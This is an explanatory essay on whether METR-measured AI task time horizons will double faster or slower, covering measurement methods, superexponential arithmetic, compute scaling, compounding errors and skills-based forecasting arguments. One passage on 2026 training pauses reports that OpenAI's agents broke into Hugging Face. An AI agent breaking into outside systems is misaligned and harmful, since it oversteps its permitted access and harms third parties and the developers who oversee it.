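# Will AI capability doublings speed up or slow down?

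## What a capability doubling is and how it is measured

A capability doubling is a twofold increase in the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model has a "time horizon" of two hours if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024 on. Forecasters disagree about whether later doublings will take less time than earlier ones, the same time, or more.

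Forecasts of very capable AI extend the trend through many doublings, so a small change from one doubling to the next compounds. In a note on the limits of the method, METR points to a parameter in a prominent forecasting model that sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can put the model's date for the first AI able to take over an AI company's coding work anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

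The question also bears on a dispute that began in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI models speed up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In the same weeks, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that he now expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up in AI progress, in 2027.

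### From human task times to a horizon

METR starts by timing people. Kwa and colleagues gathered 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. One of the long ones, speeding up a Python tool for testing trades by writing custom code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years of experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average on which one very slow run has little effect. Where nobody had succeeded, the researchers estimated the length.

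Models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and METR scores every run as a success or a failure. For each model it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and the steepness β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve.

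METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β, the slope of the curve relating success to task length, at roughly 0.6 when task length is counted in doublings. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed about 65% of the time on 8-hour tasks, 35% on 32-hour tasks, and 80% on tasks of a little over 3 hours. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons had nearly identical doubling times, 204 and 207 days, but METR acknowledges that the estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation of the trend than it may seem. Both are calculated from the same two-parameter curve and must grow at the same rate as long as β stays constant.

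METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, and adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is therefore not the length of time an AI runs unattended. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

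The human in the comparison is also new to the work. METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a handful of real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The tasks are also tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 on METR's own "messiness" score and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark implies.

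None of this necessarily spoils the trend, since a measure that is too high by a constant factor still doubles at the right times. Individual estimates are imprecise (for Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours), but the errors are largely correlated across models, and Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point. An error that grows with task length, however, would distort the shape of the curve. Most of the longer tasks lack human timings, and METR acknowledges that systematically misjudging their length could make the recent pace look faster or slower than it was.

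The original tasks also ran out at the long end, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. METR published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the added tasks are estimates.

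### Exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth

Let d be the time the next doubling takes, and let r be the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it. With r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential. With r below 1 each doubling is quicker than the last: superexponential growth. With r above 1 each is slower, and growth is subexponential. The time for n doublings is the sum d + dr + dr² and so on, which comes to

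d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

or simply n × d when r = 1.

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours, its successors need seven doublings to reach one work-year, or about 2,000 hours (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). When they reach it depends on how long the doublings take. In this example, the first takes four months.

| r | Successive doubling times, in months | Time to one work-year | Horizon after 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
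| 0.9 | 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6, 2.4, 2.1 | about 21 months | about 44,000 hours |
| 1 | 4.0 each time | 28 months | 2,048 hours |
| 1.1 | 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 6.4, 7.1 | about 38 months | about 760 hours |

If each doubling takes 10% less or more time than the one before, the horizon reaches one work-year seven months earlier or ten months later than it would with a constant doubling time. The effect on the horizon at a fixed date is much larger. After 28 months, the horizon is 22 work-years in the fast case and less than five work-months in the slow case.

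These cases barely differ over the first few doublings. The first three take 10.8 months at r = 0.9, 12 months at r = 1 and 13.2 months at r = 1.1. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling. Errors that models share partly cancel when the models are compared, but a year of data is still a poor basis for picking a row of the table.

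When r = 0.9, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time approaches d/(1 − r), here 4/0.1 = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon grows without limit by a definite date. A forecaster who uses r = 0.9 need not believe that it would stay there indefinitely. But a constant ratio below 1, however close to 1, differs in kind from faster exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in a finite time.

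### Speeding up depends on the scale

AI progress can also be measured on scales other than hours of human work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Indices of this kind use item-response theory, a method from psychological testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike an hour, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index, but the index does not require timing people on month-long projects.

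A steady rise in the index does not by itself show whether doubling times are changing. Suppose the index rises by one point a month. If every doubling of the horizon corresponds to four points, each doubling takes four months and growth in hours is exponential. If successive doublings correspond to 4 points, then 3.6, then 3.24, doubling times shrink with r = 0.9, even though the index still rises in a straight line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. That rate is measured in points per month, so it implies that horizon doubling times have nearly halved only if the number of points per doubling has stayed the same.

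*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives direct evidence that doublings are not equal steps in difficulty. It reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. The fitted curve of difficulty against log time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models improving at a steady rate would pass quickly through the doublings in the flat stretch and then appear to slow down.

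It is unclear how much of this is specific to METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This would weaken the link between completion time and difficulty in that range.

Progress can also seem to stall because of the scale used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) plots one underlying trend in two ways. The success rate on tasks of a fixed length, say one hour, has to flatten as it nears 100%, while the time horizon keeps growing. Epoch AI compared four measures and found a speed-up on three. The exception was an index built from an unusual coding benchmark. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, so ordinary exponential growth appears as a straight line, and an exponential curve would mean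 double-exponential growth in hours.

### Growth per month and growth per unit of compute

Doubling times are measured in calendar months, but time alone does not improve models, so much of the theory uses effective compute instead. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The number of months a doubling takes equals the effective compute it requires, measured in factors of ten, divided by the factors of ten that developers add per month. If a doubling requires a third of a factor of ten (about 2.2 times as much effective compute) and effective compute grows tenfold a year, doublings take four months. If developers add only half a factor of ten a year, doublings take eight months, even though long tasks are no harder for AI to learn.

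The observed ratio r therefore depends on both how much effective compute each doubling requires and how fast effective compute grows, so a steady trend may hide two changes that offset each other. For example, if each doubling required 10% fewer factors of ten of effective compute than the one before, while the growth of effective compute also slowed by 10%, the calendar doubling time would stay the same.

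Fogelson and colleagues describe earlier analyses in which the time horizon follows a power law in training compute, so that each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and in which a general capability index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If both held exactly, every capability doubling would require the same multiple of compute, and the pace would depend only on how fast effective compute grows. The power law rests partly on horizons that researchers inferred from benchmark scores, so it is weak evidence about tasks that take weeks or months.

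"Inherent superexponentiality" is the claim that the required amount falls as tasks get longer, so horizons would grow superexponentially even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. One argument for it is almost true by definition. In an appendix that the software blog emptysqua.re quotes, Kwa and colleagues reason that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon at that rate. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must have been faster than exponential. Todd replies that this seems true but implies no date, and may reflect the measure more than any gain in skill.

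The argument also assumes that people can complete tasks of any length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that there is little reason to expect humans to succeed half the time on arbitrarily long and difficult tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had hired and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. Still, measuring models against the human success rate at each task length, instead of a fixed 50%, could produce a differently shaped curve for the same models.

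Research feedback instead speeds up the research that produces each doubling. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a company that hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into stages. A higher ECI yields more research labour, which yields more total research effort, which yields a higher ECI. He asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even with computing power held fixed, since experiments need computers as well as researchers. The loop could shorten doubling times even if every doubling were as demanding as the last, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could then halt the acceleration. Under inherent superexponentiality, doubling times would shrink even if no AI company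 used its models in its own research, provided that effective compute kept growing at its old rate.

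## The case that doublings follow computing power

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers were training their largest models with four to five times more compute each year. The simplest explanation for why horizons have doubled so regularly is this growth in compute. It doesn't require long tasks to be getting easier or harder for AI, or AI to be speeding up research. If it is right, doublings will slow down when developers can no longer get enough chips, electricity or money to keep increasing compute at the same rate.

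### From error rates to horizons

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives the horizon in steps:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

The approximation holds when the per-step error rate ε is small. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 99% of steps right, whose chance of success falls below 50% at 69 steps. If the agent gets 99.5% of steps right, that happens at 139 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, whatever success rate is used to define it.

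Each doubling of the length of task a model can finish takes a smaller gain in single-step accuracy than the last. The first doubling takes half a percentage point, the next a quarter, and the one after that an eighth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can therefore suggest a slowdown while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

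As developers train with more compute C, the error rate typically falls as a power law, ε ∝ C^(−α). The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows in proportion to C^α. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the horizon doubles every ln 2 / (α ln g) years. Fogelson and colleagues combine these steps to explain METR's trend. The doubling time doesn't depend on how long tasks already are, so it stays constant for as long as g does.

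The formula predicts the shape of the trend but underestimates its speed. Using the exponent from Chinchilla, a standard study of how language models' prediction error shrinks with scale, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling of the horizon would take more than three years, whereas METR found seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined the relation more directly by comparing models of different sizes within the same family. They found an exponent of about 0.45 for the horizon itself, which means a doubling takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. Error at predicting text is evidently a poor proxy for the mistakes that end an agent's run, so the case for compute rests more on the fitted relation than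 on the derivation.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures tasks in human time, so the argument needs a version in minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supplied one. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

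Here t is the length of the task and h, the half-life, is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so reaching a two-day horizon requires a higher chance of success on each day.

The 50% horizon then determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If the horizon doubles every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. If it doubles every four months, they would take about two years.

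Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the half-life prediction given the noise, and his curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has one more parameter. But across models, the gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons amounts to a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, consistently below the half-life prediction. This means agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a half-life predicts.

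In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-rate model after seeing METR's data fitted to a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k). The parameter k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant when k = 1 and falls when k is below 1, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI models, compared with 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, so METR's measured ratios lie between the predictions of the constant-rate and Weibull models.

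This revision barely weakens the compute account. The estimates of k hardly moved as models improved, and nearly all the progress came from a uniformly lower failure rate, so horizons at every success rate would still double together. The revision matters a lot for how useful the agents are, because the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. Ord concedes that there isn't enough data to tell which curve is right.

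The risk may not fall during a task, either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that tasks of equal length can differ in risk per minute. At long lengths nearly all the successes come from the safer tasks, so the average success rate falls more slowly than any single constant risk would predict, even if the risk is constant within every task. A curve of success against length fits both explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can separate them under some assumptions. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the runs suggest a rising risk, but in the second release that result disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people completed while being timed. Zhao also says the data cannot verify the assumptions, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics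 in this single-author preprint, so the finding of a rising risk deserves less weight than the objection to inferring a falling risk from the curve.

Zhao also cites a result from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that fits poorly with the idea that failures come from accumulating slips. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. To a large extent, then, a model either can do a given task or cannot. The derivation still holds if ε is the share of steps that a model does not know how to do, because longer tasks contain more such steps and halving the share still doubles the horizon. But more compute would then have to give models new abilities, whereas under the original interpretation it only had to reduce their slips.

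### Errors that breed errors

The derivation also assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Each step was trivial and required no outside knowledge or planning.

The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best one, with 32 billion parameters, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to exceed 4% per turn to produce that result, far more than the model's error rate on the first turn. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking. The researchers declined to call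 this a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on turn 100. Accuracy on that turn dropped further the more mistakes the researchers planted in the record, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers suspect that models trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

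*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar effect in more realistic work, using repeated runs of the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon. After an agent made a tool call outside the usual sequence, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too.

The effect disappeared in the adding task when Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These models kept their accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the formula above, those lengths imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of 0.04 percentage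 points in step accuracy.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and adding up numbers is very different from running a software project. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. The result only partly supports the compute account. Larger models sustained longer runs, as the account predicts, but a new training method fixed a failure that increasing model size had not.

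### Catching mistakes

People make mistakes all the time on long jobs and finish them anyway, because they notice and go back. Let c be the share of its mistakes that an agent catches and repairs. Only the rest can ruin the task, so the horizon becomes

n ≈ ln(1/q) / (ε(1 − c))

The table below shows five imaginary generations of a model. With each generation, the error rate halves and the share of mistakes caught rises by ten percentage points.

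| Generation | Step accuracy | Mistakes caught | 50% horizon without repair, in steps | 50% horizon with repair, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 69 | 139 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 60% | 139 | 347 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 70% | 277 | 924 |
| 4 | 99.875% | 80% | 555 | 2,773 |
| 5 | 99.94% | 90% | 1,109 | 11,090 |

Without repair, the horizon doubles every generation. With repair, it grows by a factor of 2.5, then 2.7, then 3, then 4. The jumps get bigger because catching 60% of mistakes instead of 50% removes a fifth of the uncaught ones, while catching 90% instead of 80% removes half. If generations arrive at regular intervals, the horizon grows superexponentially even though compute keeps growing at the same rate.

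It depends on c rising in that particular way, though. Doublings keep getting shorter only if the uncaught share shrinks by a larger fraction each generation. If that share shrank by the same fraction each time, the doubling time would be shorter than step accuracy alone implies, but it would stay constant.

In practice, a mistake often does its damage later, which gives the agent time to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent that moves between a clean state and a contaminated one, and can fail only from the contaminated state. In its illustrative case, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated agent has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never recovers, its long-run risk of failure is 3% per step. If a contaminated agent has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, the long-run risk drops to about 0.26% per step and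 the agent's horizon is more than ten times as long, though it makes initial mistakes at the same rate.

Current agents seem to be poor at recovering from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely detect it, though the paper calls this finding directional because the samples were small. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave five models up to seven further attempts after a failed check. They recovered 87.9% of the time on the smallest workloads and 73.0% on workloads about sixteen times larger. The unrepaired share therefore more than doubled as the work got longer, whereas the figures in the table require it to fall.

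More capable models aren't automatically better at recovering from their own errors. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. Those are old models, and the stronger one's remaining errors were presumably harder to spot. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and thought newer models were markedly better than a version of GPT-4 at adapting to their mistakes.

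Developers can also add error checking outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into tiny steps, assigns them to many agents and corrects errors along the way. Without correction, a single agent would need an error rate below one in a million per step to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. The method requires a task that someone can split into small, checkable steps, and most of METR's longer tasks aren't like that.

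### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues turn the compute account into a forecast. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, with A standing for the gain from better algorithms. Researchers raise A by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. The model borrows its equation for this from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute that a company spends on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady exponential rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Assuming that compute for training and compute for experiments grow together,

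growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the exponent of about 0.45. A slowdown in compute therefore hits twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress halves within months, horizon growth halves, and each doubling takes twice as long.

This argument requires γ to be constant, which Whitfill and colleagues infer because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the horizon rose roughly as a power law with a similar exponent in both families. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for the amount of training data. The trend flattens slightly at the highest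 levels of compute, as it would if returns to compute were diminishing. The researchers do not consider the test decisive, and two families are too few to make it so.

The model bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, under which growth slows from about 2028. It projects a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. If the bend at the top of the line is real, the delays are much longer, with a one-week horizon at 50% success delayed by seven years instead of two.

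The calendar dates start from an older trend, with doublings every seven months. If the pace has been faster since then, every milestone would come earlier. The delays would also be shorter, because more doublings would happen before compute growth slows.

### Money, chips and power

Spending has not slowed yet. After the first quarter, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to late July, 106% more than a year earlier (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, 2026). In September, Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in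 operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Spending is growing more slowly than training compute did. If spending rises 77% a year, training compute can grow fourfold to fivefold a year only if other sources supply another factor of 2.3 to 2.8. Cheaper computation supplies part of that. Companies can also move hardware from serving customers to training, but only until there is none left to move. Two more years of 77% growth would take the four companies' annual spending past $2 trillion. Fogelson and colleagues note that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost, which it has so far.

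Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and compute. That is slightly earlier than OpenAI's projections imply. He also doubts that reinforcement learning turns compute into skill efficiently, and he doesn't see letting models run for longer on each task as an easy way to avoid the slowdown. Fogelson and colleagues cite his analysis as finding that longer runs bring sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

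Developers also deliberately held back compute in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A two-week pause lengthens one four-month doubling by about an eighth and doesn't affect later ones, especially as new chips keep arriving during the pause. Pauses would have to last much longer or keep recurring to change the trend.

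### Whether algorithms can outrun compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the number or quality of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a feedback loop in which research keeps accelerating without more chips. They acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before such a loop begins. People who expect algorithms to improve faster than compute grows think the assumption is wrong, or soon will be.

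Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year. The table uses their numbers to show how much their assumption matters. It compares that assumption with the opposite one, that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Doubling time if algorithmic progress follows compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year |
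|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 7 months | 7 months |
| Twofold | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | Longer with every doubling | 14 to 15 months |

If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, stopping compute growth entirely would slow progress about as much as halving it does in the paper's model. The estimate of 3.5 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to about 37, and at the upper end compute would hardly matter.

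The truth presumably lies between the columns, since research needs both people and experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model, giving them a weight of about two thirds and compute about one third. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of human staff grows slowly, by a factor of about 1.6 a year at OpenAI. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep horizons on trend. No company can hire at that rate. Copies of an AI system that could do the work might multiply that fast, but running them also takes compute. The equation may also overstate how easily extra labour can replace missing experiments.

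Some past gains did not come from larger models. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, training models to reason fixed a weakness that more parameters had not, and a version of Qwen3 with a redesigned architecture beat larger models of the standard design. Some of these gains still require more compute, since a model that reasons generates far more text. Fogelson and colleagues also cite research in which much algorithmic progress depended on scale, so new methods helped most in the models with the most compute. If that is typical, slower compute growth would make new algorithms both rarer and less useful.

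The best argument against the compute account comes from recent data. Whitfill and colleagues' argument depends on horizons and compute having grown at constant rates, but Epoch AI has since found a speed-up on three of four capability measures. If compute kept growing at its old rate during the speed-up, horizons do not simply follow compute. A defender of the compute account could answer that companies had only just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and were increasing that spending much faster than their total spending. In that case, progress should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget and can grow no faster than the budget itself.

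## The case for faster doublings: longer tasks need fewer new skills

Daniel Kokotajlo expects each doubling of AI time horizons to require a smaller multiple of effective compute than the one before. If horizons simply follow computing power, that multiple stays the same. He made his case in March 2025 on the forum LessWrong, in a comment under METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. His example was AI systems that can do ten-year tasks almost without fail but can't do 160-year tasks. They would need four more doublings, which would take another two years at six months each. Kokotajlo found this hard to believe. He argued that at some point AI systems will have whatever it takes to do a task of any length as well as a professional. He suggested that each doubling might take about 10% less time than the last. A quick calculation he made on that basis with his colleague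 Eli Lifland put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028.

One of the METR paper's authors replied that they basically agreed, but had left the reasoning out because any forecast built on it would depend heavily on prior judgement, such as whether each doubling is 10% or 20% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the time to an infinite horizon is 40 months at 10% and 20 months at 20%.

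Kokotajlo's comment makes two separate arguments. The first is that long tasks require few skills that slightly shorter tasks don't. The second is almost a matter of definition. An AI that matches people at every task length has an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

### Counting the skills

Kokotajlo reasoned that if an AI can do tasks only up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that starts to matter at that length. People have a limited number of skills that AI lacks. If someone sorted these skills by the task length at which each becomes important, he would expect a great many at short lengths, a decent number at medium lengths, and a few at longer lengths, with no new ones beyond perhaps a few years.

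Software work makes this fairly intuitive. To correct a misspelled variable name, which takes a minute, a programmer has to know the language and understand an error message. To track down a bug in unfamiliar code, which might take an hour, the programmer also has to find the relevant files, guess at a cause, test the guess, drop it if the test fails, and remember what they have already tried. Compared with a one-year project, a two-year project requires people to keep the code maintainable for longer, cope with more changes of plan, and recall why somebody made a decision eighteen months ago. But the one-year project already demands all of this to some degree, so it's hard to name a skill that only the two-year project needs.

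That comparison makes the argument look a bit stronger than it is, because going from a minute to an hour takes six doublings and going from one year to two takes one. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* compares two spans of between 16 and 17 doublings each, from one second to one day and from one year to 100,000 years. The group expects the jump from a second to a day to require more new skills. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who spent twenty years building Facebook one stage at a time, programming the website, then raising money, then hiring. He had many smaller skills and could learn new ones, combine them and work out which to use, so he didn't need a separate skill of carrying out twenty-year projects.

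Made-up numbers can illustrate how this would shorten doubling times. Say the next doubling requires 40 new skills and AI systems gain ten a month, so it takes four months. If each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last, the one after that requires 36 and takes 3.6 months, and so on. All the remaining doublings together require 40/0.1 = 400 new skills, which AI systems gain in 40 months. After that, no task is too long for them. If tasks longer than a few years require no new skills, as Kokotajlo guessed, AI systems reach that point sooner.

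The calculation assumes that AI systems learn skills at a constant rate, and another commenter asked Kokotajlo why they would. If each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last but each skill takes 11% longer to learn, every doubling still takes four months. To predict whether doublings will speed up, we need some idea of how hard the new skills are to learn as well as how many there are.

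Trinley Goldenberg raised a different problem in the discussion under *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. AI systems acquire skills gradually, so they might be at 50% of the human level, then 60%, then 70%. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the default case, and said it complicated the argument without changing the conclusion. Goldenberg didn't see how the argument still worked. It can work if the total improvement needed for each doubling keeps shrinking, but introspection is much less help in judging whether that happens. A two-year project clearly requires few skills that a one-year project doesn't, but it's far from obvious that it requires only slightly more of each one. For example, planning at 70% of the human level could be good enough for a month-long project but far too weak for a year-long one.

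### Planning as a general skill

Lifland, the AI Futures Project's in-house forecaster, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He divides skills into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency. Someone with months of work ahead splits it into parts and attempts one. If it works, they move on to the next, and if it doesn't, they try again or change the plan. To do this well, they need to plan, divide up work sensibly, sense which directions are promising, and notice and correct their own mistakes. They use these skills repeatedly at every level of the project.

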